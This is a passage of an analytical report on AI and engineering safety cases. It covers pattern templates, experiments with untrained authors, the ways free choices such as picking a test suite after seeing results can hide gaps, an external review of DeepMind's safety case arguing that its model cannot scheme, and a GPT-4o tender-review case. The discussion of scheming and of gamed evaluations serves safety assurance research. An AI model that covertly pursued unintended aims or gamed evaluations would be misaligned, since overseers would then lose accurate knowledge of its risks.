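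Adding a class called "everyone else" guarantees that the sets cover *S*, however broadly the team defines it. But the author then needs evidence that people nobody has thought of can't succeed either. This moves the problem from the condition to a sub-claim, where it is easier to see. Solving it is still just as hard unless the developer has a safeguard that works regardless of who the attacker is, such as preventing the assistant from opening any file that its user couldn't open.

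Murphy and colleagues require that a template's condition be decidable, meaning that some procedure always gives a yes or no answer. That works when *S* is the set of alarm states in a model, because those states are labelled in the model. One of their templates searches a model for these states, with a separate sub-claim that the search finds all of them and nothing else. But "everyone who might attack the assistant" isn't stored anywhere for a program to search. Somebody has to replace that phrase with a finite list before the check can run, and the proof doesn't cover this step. Murphy and colleagues let the engineer decide whether to leave a property in ordinary language, which they note gives weaker assurance that the argument is sound.

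Proxy tasks have the same limitation. The reasoning in an inability argument can be perfectly valid:

1. Anyone who could carry out the real attack could solve at least 14 of these 40 tasks.
2. A non-expert using the model can't solve 14 of them.
3. Therefore, a non-expert using the model can't carry out the real attack.

Software could confirm that the third line follows from the first two, and that the recorded score is below 14. It couldn't confirm that the first line is true, because that line is a claim about how attacks work. If real attackers mostly succeed through stolen passwords and the tasks are all about finding flaws in code, the first line is false and the score is a poor measure of the danger.

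### Whether the remaining judgements are few and visible

Supporters of this view can accept all of these limits and reply that the judgements left to people are at least few and easy to find. Denney and Pai expect automation to free engineers and certifiers to choose suitable patterns and decide what evidence the claims need. Reviewers could also look for fallacies in the small pattern instead of in the much larger argument that software builds from it.

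Templates could considerably reduce the work of reviewing a safety case. Denney and Pai mention a preliminary safety case for monitoring aircraft on the ground at airports that ran to about 200 pages, and part of a case for an unmanned aircraft that had over 500 elements. If software had built most of those elements from a handful of patterns, a reviewer could check the reasoning in each pattern once. In the attacker example, the reviewer wouldn't have to study the inference, only whether the list of attackers is wide enough and whether the evidence supports each sub-claim. A reviewer with an hour is more likely to ask about suppliers if those are the only two questions than if the reviewer has to find them in 200 pages.

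Reviewing a pattern covers only what stays the same between uses. For example, the stated justification in Denney and Pai's pattern for physical systems is that engineers have dealt with a system's failure hazards if they have dealt with the failures of its parts. A reviewer might ask about simultaneous failures and add a condition. Someone would still have to check that condition for each new system, because aircraft may differ in whether they can survive losing radio and navigation together.

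The remaining judgements may also be the hardest. In the invented cyber test earlier in this report, software could have confirmed that the author had filled in every row of the table and that the score was below the pass mark. The safety of the release depended on whether the tasks represented real attacks, but that would have been only one question among many. Reviewers also cannot see a condition unless the template's writers thought of it.

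Denney and Pai present the benefits of automation as a hypothesis, based partly on their own experience with unmanned aircraft, and say they plan to evaluate AdvoCATE on other aviation projects. They say that evaluating safety arguments is still largely a human activity. A developer who adopts this approach therefore needs experts to write the template and others to judge the conditions that software can't check. The developer could save much of the expert time spent writing the argument itself, but can leave that work to its own staff only if the people who check the conditions are independent of those staff and know the subject well enough to reject the argument when the conditions aren't met.

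## What happens when people without assurance training write safety cases

The three views predict different results when an untrained person fills in a template. If the template supplies enough of the reasoning, the safety case should be sound. If safety arguments need trained authors, the safety case should look complete but contain gaps the author didn't notice. If a template works only when its conditions hold, untrained authors should do well only where somebody has written those conditions down. Researchers could test these predictions by giving untrained people a template and having experts judge the safety cases they write, but there has been little research on how well any safety case method works.

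Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, warn that people who work on safety cases risk "a crisis of legitimacy" unless they find trustworthy evidence that their methods are useful. All three worked at the University of York, where Kelly and McDermid developed patterns, and they aren't opponents of the method. They say there are very few reports of pattern reuse, especially between organisations, mainly because so few people publish their experiences. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether companies rarely use patterns or use them often without reporting it.

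One of the main studies of whether assurance cases work, by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill for NASA in 2017, relied entirely on published literature and on interviews in which people reported their own results. Those interviewed may have overstated the benefits, since someone who has spent a year on a safety case is unlikely to call it a waste of time.

Better evidence is hard to get. Companies keep their safety cases confidential, accidents are too rare to count in a short study, and few managers would pay for the same safety case twice so that researchers could compare two methods. Habli and colleagues also think that results depend heavily on the setting. They hypothesize that a clearer argument would make little difference to the wheel-braking software of a piloted airliner but would reduce safety incidents with software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. To test this, they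 would compare a GSN safety case with a list of hazards and with the documents that DO-178C requires, and count incidents caused by the software over five years. They admit this would be expensive.

Researchers don't need to wait for accidents to study whether untrained authors can write sound safety cases. They would need a group of authors, a system to write about, and someone competent to judge the arguments. Several published studies have had the authors and the system but no competent judge.

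### Experiments with patterns and tools

Shuichiro Yamamoto of Nagoya University began working on argument patterns through teaching. *An evaluation of argument patterns to reduce pitfalls of applying assurance case* (Yamamoto and Matsuno, 2013) describes mistakes that Japanese software engineers tend to make when they write assurance cases, and proposes patterns to prevent them. Yamamoto and Matsuno tried the patterns on a system that manages the devices on a local computer network. *An Evaluation of Argument Patterns Based on Data Flow* (Yamamoto, 2014) describes a similar trial on a smart-card system, using patterns based on diagrams of how data moves between a system's parts.

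Patterns based on a diagram mainly guard against omissions. If the diagram shows a router, a server and the connection between them, the author can see that each needs a claim. The author has to find out elsewhere whether those claims are true.

Yamamoto went on to write more than 50 patterns for different kinds of engineering document, but every new kind of diagram needed another. Yamamoto, Morisaki and Atsumi (2017), in *A Practical Approach to develop assurance case*, therefore proposed one procedure for any diagram that consists of elements and the relations between them. The author begins with the claim that the system has some quality, such as safety, and then:

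1. divides it into a claim about the elements and a claim about the relations
2. divides each of these by type, and then into one claim for each item in the diagram
3. divides the quality into its parts, if it has any
4. lists the risks to each of the lowest claims, with evidence that a countermeasure deals with each risk.

For the document assistant in earlier examples, the elements might be an employee, the assistant and the document store. The relations would be the employee's requests and the assistant's searches of the store. An author following the procedure would have five claims to support before dividing the quality or listing any risks.

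Yamamoto and colleagues wrote a program that does much of this work and tried it on a diagram of the program itself. The finished case, with 218 claims and 165 items of evidence, took 275 minutes to write without the program and 47 minutes with it, including 28 minutes to describe the diagram, the qualities and the countermeasures in a form the program could read. The 47 minutes allowed about 17 seconds for each item of evidence, so the author had time to name a test report but not to read it. They compared only the time and don't say who wrote the two versions.

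Saving time may also have a drawback. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers understand their system better, which might not happen if software did the writing. An author who spends nearly four more hours with a diagram has more chance to notice that something is missing from it.

A separate experiment gives a better idea of what beginners write. Yamamoto and colleagues had 14 graduate students each write an assurance case for the claim that an electric kettle heats water safely. Two graduate students with experience of assurance cases reviewed the cases and found that many listed a lot of risks but no countermeasures. One of these cases listed missing and incorrect readings from the water and temperature sensors, and a heater that stays on after the water boils. The student who wrote it attached test results but didn't say what in the kettle would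 deal with a bad reading.

A template with a blank for a countermeasure beside each risk could easily keep students from omitting countermeasures, but a student could still fill the blank with something weak, such as a warning in the manual. The reviewers didn't mark anything as missing when they read the cases. They found the omissions after they redrew each case as a map of the system, its risks and its countermeasures.

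### A student finds a flaw in OpenSSL

In another of the Nagoya experiments, a fourth-year undergraduate wrote an assurance case for part of OpenSSL, free software that many websites use to encrypt connections. The student followed a procedure for turning a written specification of what the software should do into an argument. Each of the lowest-level claims in the argument needed a piece of the program's code as evidence. If the student couldn't find code for a claim, that counted as a defect in the program.

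The student spent ten hours extracting 11 requirements from 3,584 lines of specification, and another five hours building the argument. Finding the code took a further eight hours. The student found it for ten of the requirements, in a file of nearly 3,500 lines. The remaining requirement was that the program should stop if a key wasn't valid for the chosen method of encryption, and no code made it stop. This omission was a real vulnerability in OpenSSL. (The paper's conclusion gives the totals as 12 requirements and 11 found, but the description of the experiment gives 11 and ten.)

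This is encouraging for people who think templates can help non-specialists. The student didn't have to suspect a flaw, because the missing code left an obvious gap in the argument. But the gap appeared only because somebody had already written down what the program should do. If the specification had left out the rule about invalid keys, the argument would have had no gap. The previous section described the same problem, since software could detect that an author had forgotten suppliers only if the security team had listed them as possible attackers.

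Yamamoto and colleagues think that reviewers who used this procedure would very probably have prevented the vulnerability, but one student and one file are weak evidence for that. They don't say whether the student knew that this version of OpenSSL had a flaw, and nobody tested whether a student who only compared the code with the specification would have found it as quickly.

### Help with design and with notation

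*Mitigating Security Threats Using Tactics and Patterns* compares two kinds of help for beginners in computer security. In its experiment, 40 undergraduates changed the design of a tsunami alert system to protect it from attackers. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students who used patterns scored an average of 3.0 for dealing with the threats, while those who used "tactics", which are more general design options, scored 1.9. According to the paper, earlier studies with professionals had the opposite result.

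Patterns may therefore help novices more than professionals, who perhaps already know much of what a pattern contains. If the same is true of safety arguments, a trial with experienced authors could underestimate how useful a template is to beginners. But the students were designing a system and didn't have to argue that it was safe, and someone can choose a good safeguard and still give a bad reason for believing it is enough.

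Some non-specialists may also have trouble with the notation. *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined* (Heavner and Holloway, 2017) points out that readers of a diagram have to learn what every symbol means before they can follow the argument. It proposes two alternatives, a structured document and a table. The document includes fill-in-the-blank sentences. One amounts to "We argue this claim because of these sub-claims", and a longer version adds a blank for the warrant, which is the reason the sub-claims support the claim.

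An untrained author would probably prefer the shorter sentence and could write the whole safety case with it, never giving a warrant. Heavner and Holloway cite studies in which readers who knew little about a subject learned more from texts that spelled out every step, while readers who knew more benefited from working out some steps themselves. Those studies were about reading, not writing, but they suggest that a template for beginners should require the longer sentence.

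### Researchers who had never used the patterns

In *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues (2011) tried Hawkins and Kelly's catalogue of software patterns on two real projects. They wanted to know whether software developers would find the patterns easy to apply, whether the patterns suited different systems, and whether the resulting arguments focused on how software could contribute to an accident. They also wanted reviewers to be able to judge easily whether an argument was good enough.

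One project was the Wildcat, a prototype driverless vehicle from BAE Systems. The researchers who wrote its safety argument had never used the patterns and had limited experience of safety cases. Their argument covered one part of one hazard, a collision after the vehicle loses its GPS signal.

The patterns start from the ways in which software could contribute to a hazard, but the researchers had written a requirement that the vehicle keep to its last good path until the signal came back. This didn't specify whether hardware or software should keep it on the path, or what could go wrong. After some confusion, the researchers rewrote the requirement as a failure in which the software doesn't plan a safe path when the signal is lost or blocked.

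They could then work out what the software had to do. If the signal disappeared briefly, the vehicle would use its motion sensors to estimate its position. Errors in this estimate grow over time, so the vehicle would stop after 30 seconds without a signal. The researchers recorded that stopping was also dangerous, because an enemy might capture the vehicle.

The patterns seem to have changed how these beginners thought about the problem. A blank that can only be filled in with a failure makes the author look for ways the system might be unsafe, which is what Leveson wants engineers to do. Such a blank might have helped the engineer in the earlier example who overlooked the image leak.

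The York researchers had advantages that an AI developer's staff might not have. The project had already analysed the hazards of the wider system that included the Wildcat, and all four researchers worked at the university where Hawkins and Kelly had written the patterns. They also stopped before attaching any evidence, so they never had to decide how much evidence was enough.

Hawkins and colleagues conclude from this project that the patterns are "fairly easy to understand". They also say users need clearer guidance on filling in the patterns, particularly for large and complex safety cases. They were assessing their own patterns, and they don't report that anyone outside the group checked whether the argument was sound.

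The other project was safety-critical software for an aircraft. A component called the safety monitor checked every critical command and blocked any that broke a set of safety rules. Hawkins and colleagues used the patterns to find a weakness in the plan for testing the monitor. The developers intended to test small pieces of it against their detailed design, but they hadn't shown that this design correctly captured the safety rules, so a piece could pass its test and still let a dangerous command through.

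The aircraft developers also noticed that they spent much of their effort on general quality work instead of on particular ways the software could contribute to a hazard. Hawkins and colleagues think that without the patterns, the team might have found the weaknesses later, when they would have been more expensive to correct. This is plausible, but no second team worked without the patterns as a comparison.

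### Clinicians in the Safer Clinical Systems programme

In the Safer Clinical Systems programme, hospital staff in England and Scotland had to write complete safety cases about their own work, with real evidence. It was the first documented attempt to use safety cases for clinical pathways, the steps in a patient's care. A team at Warwick University developed the programme with money from the Health Foundation, a charity, which said the aim was to develop hospitals' own ability to find and correct weaknesses without imposing ready-made solutions.

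Eight hospital sites took part from 2011 to 2014. Five of them continued until 2016, along with one new site. One team studied how doctors and nurses hand over patients between the day and night shifts. Another looked at how patients with Parkinson's disease get their medicines when they move between their family doctor and the hospital.

The clinicians had much more help than someone who downloads a template. In the main phase, they received in-person training, a reference manual, telephone support, and advice from a team of clinicians and experts. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* describes the methods they learned from other industries, including failure modes and effects analysis, in which people list how each step could go wrong and what would result. In the later phase, teams had less individual support and were supposed to build on what they had already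 learned.

Each safety case had to describe the pathway, its main hazards and the measures taken to control them. It also needed a "safety claim" about how safe the pathway now was, and a "confidence argument" explaining how the team had reduced the risks as low as reasonably practicable. This was only the outline of a template, which listed the parts clinicians had to write but didn't supply the reasoning to connect them.

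Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023) evaluated the programme in *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* They conducted 143 interviews, observed the teams for more than 850 hours, and analysed 13 safety cases. A 14th was expected, but one site couldn't complete the programme and didn't produce one. The safety cases were 14 to 40 pages long, excluding summaries and appendices.

The clinicians did well at finding hazards. Eleven of the safety cases gave the number of hazards found, which ranged from five to 99, and half of these listed 22 or more. Staff who had worked in a hospital for years learned about practices they hadn't known existed. Some hazards came from poor communication or confusion about who was responsible for a task, and the teams could often do something about these.

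The teams did much worse at arguing that the pathway was safe. None of the 13 safety cases had a clear safety claim with a strong argument behind it. Some teams listed their project activities where the safety claim should have been. Others made a separate claim for each hazard and none for the pathway as a whole. No site explicitly discussed whether it had reduced the risks to as low as reasonably practicable, although this was the purpose of the confidence argument. Some teams claimed improvements that their statistics didn't support.

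A hypothetical team studying handovers might write, "We held six workshops and introduced a new form." This describes an activity, and it could be true even if the form made handovers worse. A safety claim would be closer to "The night team gets the information it needs for at least 98% of patients." The team would then have to measure this and explain why 98% was good enough.

### Why the clinicians' arguments were weak

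Some of the clinicians may have made weak safety claims because their pathways weren't safe. Many of the problems they found, such as too few staff or computer systems that couldn't exchange information, were beyond their control. In its safety case, one team listed 99 ways its pathway could fail and said the pathway needed a radical redesign. Another team told its hospital's board that its processes were unsafe. A trained author with the same evidence should have reached the same conclusion.

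This explains why teams didn't claim that their pathways were safe, but not why some of them listed activities instead. A team can write "This pathway is not acceptably safe, for these reasons" as clearly as the opposite. Liberati and colleagues say that some teams didn't understand how their evidence and analysis would contribute to a safety claim. They suggest that the teams' lack of expertise in safety science may be one reason most of the safety cases focused more on how the team had studied the risks than on how safe the pathway had become.

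The teams also struggled to decide where a pathway began and ended. A single pathway could involve dozens of systems and procedures, from infusion pumps to meetings between departments. Clinicians could assess these one at a time, but found it much harder to work out how they affected one another. Well into the later phase, they still had trouble writing safety cases, despite their earlier training.

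The hospital teams may have been short of time as well as skill. Liberati and colleagues attribute the uneven quality of the safety cases to differences in both competence and capacity. The teams worked in busy hospitals and had other demands on them, and an expert in the same position might also have written a poor safety case. The Nimrod Review describes a poor safety case written by professionals.

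The clinicians also didn't have to satisfy a regulator. They wrote for their hospital's senior leaders, some of whom couldn't see what a safety case added to the list of risks they already kept. Habli and colleagues mention that a safety case might have some of its effects only when its writers expect a regulator to review it rigorously. If so, the hospital programme lacked something important. Liberati and colleagues say their study can't show what would happen under regulation.

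Liberati and colleagues nevertheless recommend that hospitals create new jobs for people with specific expertise instead of asking more of clinical teams. In the industries where these methods originated, engineers with extensive training design the measures that control risks. They warn that doing something similar throughout healthcare could be enormously expensive. Their findings support the view that safety arguments need trained writers, but also show how much these specialists would depend on clinicians to find the hazards.

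### How far the hospital results apply to AI developers

Like the clinicians, an AI developer's evaluators know their system well but don't normally write safety arguments. They might produce an excellent list of dangerous behaviours and then describe their testing programme where they should state the safety claim.

Developers would, at least in some cases, have more power than clinicians to fix the problems they found. A developer can make a safety claim true by removing an assistant's internet access or restricting who uses it, whereas a clinician can't hire more nurses.

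Clinical teams and a developer's staff would also have different incentives. Some clinical teams hoped that a worrying safety case would persuade senior leaders to give them money and staff, which gave them a reason to be frank about risks. An evaluator whose employer wants to release a product may be under pressure to play down the risks. So the clinicians' candour is poor evidence that a developer's staff would be equally candid, even if they were equally skilled.

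One hospital leader worried that a hospital could, in theory, write hundreds of safety cases that nobody would read. This concern applies to any organisation with many systems. A program like the one from Nagoya could make the problem worse, since it reduces the time needed to write a case but not the time needed to understand it. An AI developer that updates its models often could end up with more safety cases than its reviewers can properly examine.

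### Separating the template from training and expert help

The authors in these studies had different combinations of help, so their results don't show how much a template contributes on its own.

| Authors | Structure they used | Training or experience | Expert help | Who assessed the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 graduate students, electric kettle | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Two graduate students with experience of assurance cases |
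| One undergraduate, OpenSSL | A fixed procedure based on a specification | Not reported | Not reported | Yamamoto and colleagues, who matched the missing code to a real vulnerability |
| York researchers, driverless vehicle | Detailed patterns | Limited experience of safety cases, none of these patterns | Worked at the same university as the patterns' authors | The researchers' own group |
| Clinicians, 2011–2014 | An outline of the parts | Training in person and a manual | A support team | Liberati and colleagues |
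| Clinicians, 2014–2016 | An outline of the parts | Experience from the earlier phase at five of the six sites | Less individual support | Liberati and colleagues |

Comparing the two phases of the hospital programme would not reliably show the effect of expert help. The teams had less help in the later phase, but most were also more experienced by then, and several had moved on to a different problem. Any improvement in their safety cases could have come from experience, and any decline could have come from the new problem being harder.

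Structure helped most clearly in the OpenSSL experiment, where missing code left a gap that the student could see. The Wildcat patterns probably helped too, because they led the researchers to describe a failure. Both structures were much more detailed than the hospital outline, which may explain part of the difference in results. But the tasks were also easier to define. The OpenSSL student had a written specification and the York researchers covered part of one hazard, whereas the clinicians had to judge the safety of an entire pathway.

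The clinicians' training may have helped them more with finding hazards than with writing arguments. They learned specific methods for finding hazards and already knew a great deal about how hospitals work, but they were less familiar with making and defending a safety claim. They may have needed more training in argument, or a co-author trained in assurance for that part. The evaluation didn't compare teams with and without such a co-author, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

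The cyber inability template falls between the OpenSSL procedure and the hospital outline. An untrained author could see which of its claims about the test still lacked evidence. Its side-claims that a list is complete are more like the clinicians' confidence arguments, because the author has to explain why the team has done enough. If the hospital results apply here, a developer's staff would be good at collecting test results for the template but bad at justifying its side-claims.

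A good argument may also matter most where non-specialists have the least experience to draw on. Habli and colleagues describe the McDermid Square, a diagram from British defence guidance in which less familiar problems and solutions require more extensive arguments and evidence, and more independence. They present it as a theory for researchers to test. If it is right, success in writing safety cases for a kettle or a well-specified encryption program would be weak evidence that untrained staff could write one for a new general-purpose AI model.

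## How the choices a template leaves open can hide gaps

When students left countermeasures out of their kettle safety cases, other students could find the gaps, but some gaps don't show in the finished document. An author may fill every blank with a true statement, attach genuine test results and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the template leaves free choices about what to claim, test and omit. An untrained author may make a bad choice without noticing that there was one to make. An experienced author under pressure to release a product may make the same choice on purpose, and the two safety cases would look alike.

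### Nine choices and the gaps they can hide

The examples in this table are invented and use the document assistant from earlier sections.

| Free choice | How it can hide a gap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the claim | A vague word lets the author decide later what counts as a failure | Nobody defines "misleading", so reviewers excuse doubtful summaries |
| Scope | The safety case covers less than people actually use | The tests cover permanent staff, but contractors also have accounts |
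| Comparator | The new system looks good beside a bad one | The author compares it with an old assistant that staff had stopped trusting |
| List of risks | A harm that isn't on the list needs no evidence | Nobody lists access to personnel files |
| Proxy task | The test is easier than the real work, or different from it | Short memos stand in for long contracts |
| Pass mark | The author sets it where the system will pass | The limit becomes 4% after a test gives 3% |
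| Testing effort | A weak attempt finds few failures | One engineer spends an afternoon trying to make the assistant leak a file |
| Evidence selected | Bad results stay out of the document | Three panels rate the summaries, and the report includes two |
| Branches deleted | The claim that needed support disappears | The author removes an optional branch about documents from suppliers |

Some of these choices affect one another. Goemans and colleagues say that evaluators may need only limited effort to draw out a model's abilities when the threat actor is unsophisticated. This is sensible, but an author who picks a weaker threat actor then also gets a less thorough test. The list of risks can also have gaps that a developer can't fill alone, because governments keep some methods of attack secret. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities to reduce this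 problem.

Authors face the same choices when they write a safety case without a template. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports problems with at least four of the choices in the table.

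The wording of the claim caused the most trouble, because Google DeepMind didn't define "severe harm". Barrett and his co-authors had to adopt their own definition, which included any single incident that costs more than $1 billion. The definition affects whether another part of Google DeepMind's argument is true, the premise that people working under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. Barrett and his co-authors cite the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 as a counterexample. A faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, which is above their $1 billion limit. Elsewhere, Google DeepMind describes severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and the premise might be true under that definition.

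The scope was also unclear. The safety case covers "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or about 185,000 Google employees. The list of risks did not make clear whether the argument covered a person deliberately misusing a scheming model. Barrett and colleagues judged that the proxy task results moderately supported a claim about how the model behaves in those tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the relevant abilities in real use.

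A claim can also hide how sure its author is. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that top-level claims are often yes-or-no statements, for example that releasing a system "does not pose unacceptable risk", although developers often can't make such claims without qualification. An author who is 60% sure and one who is 99% sure could write the same sentence. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their own claims have this form, and suggest that later templates assign a probability to each claim.

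The comparator can also shift over time. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI developers use a variety of baselines, and shifting baselines may create a "boiling frog" effect in which total risk rises unnoticed. For example, if developers allowed each new model to carry 10% more risk than the riskiest one already on the market, the risk after ten releases would be about 2.6 times its original level, even though every developer had kept to its margin. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of the same gradual increase and advises against including every available model in the comparison, because people can already use some widely distributed models with poor safeguards to cause significant harm.

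### Choosing a test after seeing the results

Simple arithmetic shows how much an author gains from being able to choose. Suppose a model is unsafe, and any one suite of tasks has a 20% chance of passing it by mistake. If the author has to name the suite in advance, the unsafe model passes 20% of the time. Now suppose the author can run five suites and report whichever one looks best. If the results are independent, the chance that all five suites catch the model is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that at least one passes it is

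1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

So the unsafe model now has a 67% chance of passing. The author can report a real score from a respectable suite, and every sentence in the safety case may be true.

The author's ability to choose a suite also reduces how much a reader should learn from a pass. Suppose that a safe model passes any one suite 90% of the time, and that the reader initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. After a pass on a suite named in advance, the reader should be about 82% confident that the model is safe. If the author picked the pass from five suites, the reader should be 60% confident, because an unsafe model would usually have passed at least one of them too. A reader who doesn't know about the other four suites will be much too confident.

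These figures assume that the suites are independent, and suites that test similar skills won't be. If all five always gave the same result, the chance of passing an unsafe model would stay at 20%. The true figure would probably lie between 20% and 67%. An author can also get several chances at a pass from one suite by changing how it is scored. Two possible pass marks, two limits on the number of attempts and two rules about hints give eight ways to score it. These overlap heavily, so they add less than eight separate tests would, but each can only raise the chance that something passes.

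This can happen without dishonesty. An evaluator whose model passes one suite and fails another has good reason to ask which is more realistic. An evaluator who hopes to release the model will probably inspect the suite it failed more closely, and most suites have faults that inspection can find.

Goemans and colleagues recognise this incentive in the defeater about evaluators who pick tasks the model does badly on. They suggest asking outsiders to validate the choice of tasks, or following an agreed standard for designing them. Outside validation won't solve the problem unless the outsiders know what else the developer ran. If they see only the suite that the developer kept, they could correctly confirm that it is realistic, since all five suites might be.

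### Whether failing at the easiest attacks rules out harder ones

Under the cyber inability template, the author must test at least the "easiest" risk models, on the reasoning that an AI model too weak to help with these is unlikely to help with harder attacks. This makes the work manageable, because nobody can test every combination of attacker, method and target, but it also lets the author leave most of the listed risk models untested.

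If a harder attack needs everything an easier one needs, and the same person attempts both, then someone who can't do the easier attack with the model's help can't do the harder one either. But the template's threat actors have different skills, and a model's abilities may be uneven. In an invented example, a basic attack requires getting into a network and finding a flaw in unfamiliar code, and a harder attack also requires avoiding detection.

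| Skill | Technical non-expert | Cybersecurity apprentice | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | No | Yes | No |
| Finding a flaw in unfamiliar code | No | No | Yes |
| Avoiding detection | No | Yes | No |

The non-expert can't carry out the basic attack even with the AI model's help, because neither the non-expert nor the AI model can get into the network. The AI model therefore passes the test for the easiest risk model. But the apprentice, who couldn't carry out either attack without the AI model, can now carry out the harder one, because the AI model supplies the one skill the apprentice lacked. A developer that stopped after the easiest test would have missed this.

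The order of difficulty may also differ between people and models. People find it hard to read thousands of lines of code without losing concentration, while a model might do this well but get lost clicking through an ordinary website. If the author ranks the attacks by how hard people find them, the test at the bottom of the list may not be the easiest for the model.

Goemans and colleagues do qualify the inference, writing "unlikely" rather than "impossible", and "at least" the easiest risk models. They also expect a developer to carry out a thorough risk analysis and to justify its choice of risk models. An author who did this might well notice the apprentice. But an author without training might treat the easiest risk models as the whole requirement.

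Goemans and colleagues offer no data on how often the inference holds, but a developer could collect some. It could give its past models an easy and a hard suite, and count how many failed the easy one but passed the hard one. It could also ask evaluators to predict a new model's score on the hard suite from its score on the easy one, and then run the hard suite. Goemans and colleagues mention such predictions as a way to check proxy tasks. If the predictions were often wrong, the safety case's author would need to test at least one risk model for each tier of attacker.

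### An AI reviewer for government tenders

Lee and colleagues filled in their marginal-risk pattern for an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders, which are suppliers' bids for public contracts. They include results, so readers can check how they got from the numbers to the conclusion.

In the existing process, two people score each tender separately. If their scores differ, they discuss the difference or bring in a third person. The pilot replaced one of the two scorers with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It received the tender and the scoring criteria and produced an assessment with reasons. The top claim is that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one on the relevant measures.

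To support the claim, Lee and colleagues compared pairs of human reviewers with pairs made up of a human and the AI on 200 synthetic tenders. They report that the human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time on average and the human-AI pairs 2.8% of the time, both below the 5% acceptance threshold they had set. They conclude that the AI process "can be safely adopted" alongside the existing one or as a partial replacement for it.

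The first problem is that Lee and colleagues use the threshold in two ways, which allow very different results. They define it as a limit on the difference between the two processes. That difference was −0.2 percentage points, but when they apply the threshold, they compare it with the AI process's own rate of 2.8%. In one place they give 2.8% as the difference.

| What the 5% limits | Highest rate that passes, if two people have a rate of 3.0% |
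|---|---|
| The AI process's own rate | 5.0% |
| The increase over two people | 8.0% |

A rate of 2.8% passes under either reading, so the confusion didn't change this result. A system with a rate of 6% would pass under only one, and an author could then pick the more convenient reading. Lee and colleagues also don't explain why 5% is the right figure. If the 5% limits the increase, a process more than two and a half times as inconsistent as the old one could count as no worse.

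The sample is also small. If we assume, for illustration, that each rate is the share of 200 independent tenders on which a pair disagreed, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3.5 to +3.1 percentage points. The AI process could therefore be much more consistent than two people, or about twice as inconsistent.

Even the top of the interval is below a 5-point margin, so the process would pass a correctly applied test, but only because the margin is so generous. With a margin of one point, the developer would need about 1,500 tenders for each kind of pair. (Both pairs assessed the same 200 tenders, so a proper analysis would compare them tender by tender and might give a narrower interval.)

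The rates may not be shares of tenders. The human rate of 3.0% would be six tenders out of 200, but 2.8% would be 5.6. Lee and colleagues say that the human rate "averaged" 3.0% but don't define inconsistency. With five scoring criteria per tender, the rates could be 28 and 30 disagreements out of 1,000 judgements. They could also be average gaps between scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, a gap of 2.8% of the range is about 0.11 points. The reviewers could have differed by that small amount on every tender, or they could have agreed exactly on 193 tenders and differed by 3.2 points on the other seven, which might be enough to lose a supplier a contract.

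### What agreement between reviewers leaves out

Even a well-defined rate of disagreement wouldn't show whether the reviewers were right. Suppose two people each make the wrong decision on 10% of tenders, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 18% of tenders, which then get a second look, and are both wrong on 1%. If an AI that makes exactly the same mistakes as one of them replaces the other, the rate of disagreement falls to zero and both reviewers are wrong on 10% of tenders. Ten times as many errors get through because nothing prompts a discussion.

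This example is extreme, and Lee and colleagues took the precaution of not training the AI on past tender decisions, since copying earlier reviewers would have inflated the agreement. But a model could still pick up some human weaknesses from its general training, such as a preference for polished writing.

Lee and colleagues measured agreement because tenders have no definitive correct scores, only the judgements of earlier reviewers. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) offers another approach. It gives formulas for the highest and lowest error rates consistent with the data, for people alone, AI alone and people using AI. The formulas count two kinds of wrong decision, and the user can set how much worse one is than the other. To use a method like this for tenders, the government would need to record some outcomes, such as whether winning suppliers delivered what they promised.

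The measure also covers only a small part of the claim. Lee and colleagues define risk on nine dimensions: performance, reliability, safety, security, fairness, privacy, compliance, cost and resilience. They say they also measured fairness and the quality of the reviewers' reasons, but they report figures only for inconsistency, even though the conclusion mentions fairness.

A similar study suggests that the missing figures could matter. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which shares four of its five authors with the tender case, examined an AI that replaced one of two people scoring applications. A person and the AI generally agreed less often than two people did. The study also found score shifts that might favour large vendors, and new ways for an attacker to manipulate the reviewer or extract data. It gives no figures for these findings and doesn't say whether it used the same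 data as the tender case, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Chen and colleagues also propose a stricter rule for comparisons. One system beats another only if it is no worse on any selected dimension and better on at least one. If each system is better on some dimension, the evaluator has to call them incomparable. Under this rule, a small gain in consistency couldn't make up for a loss of fairness. But the author also chooses which dimensions to select, and one who leaves out fairness can still declare the AI process the winner.

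### The reasons for the choices in the tender case

Lee and colleagues left out a separate argument for the comparator because the government had already formally accepted the two-person process and its procurement policies. Official acceptance explains why officials might want to compare the new process with the old one, but it doesn't show that the old process is safe or fair. Chen and colleagues observe that organisations often regard an existing process as acceptable because it hasn't caused a major failure, or because nobody has a better alternative. The case study therefore omits part of its own marginal-risk pattern, which requires a reason for choosing the comparator.

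Lee and colleagues ran controlled trials with 200 synthetic tenders prepared from historical scoring rubrics. This allows a direct comparison, but real suppliers want to win and may learn to write for the AI, which no supplier had a reason to do in these trials. Lee and colleagues also keep a person in every review and recommend continuous monitoring of agreement and fairness. These precautions are sensible and might be enough for a limited trial in which the AI's score can't decide who wins a contract. The reported figures don't support the broader conclusion that the process can be safely adopted.

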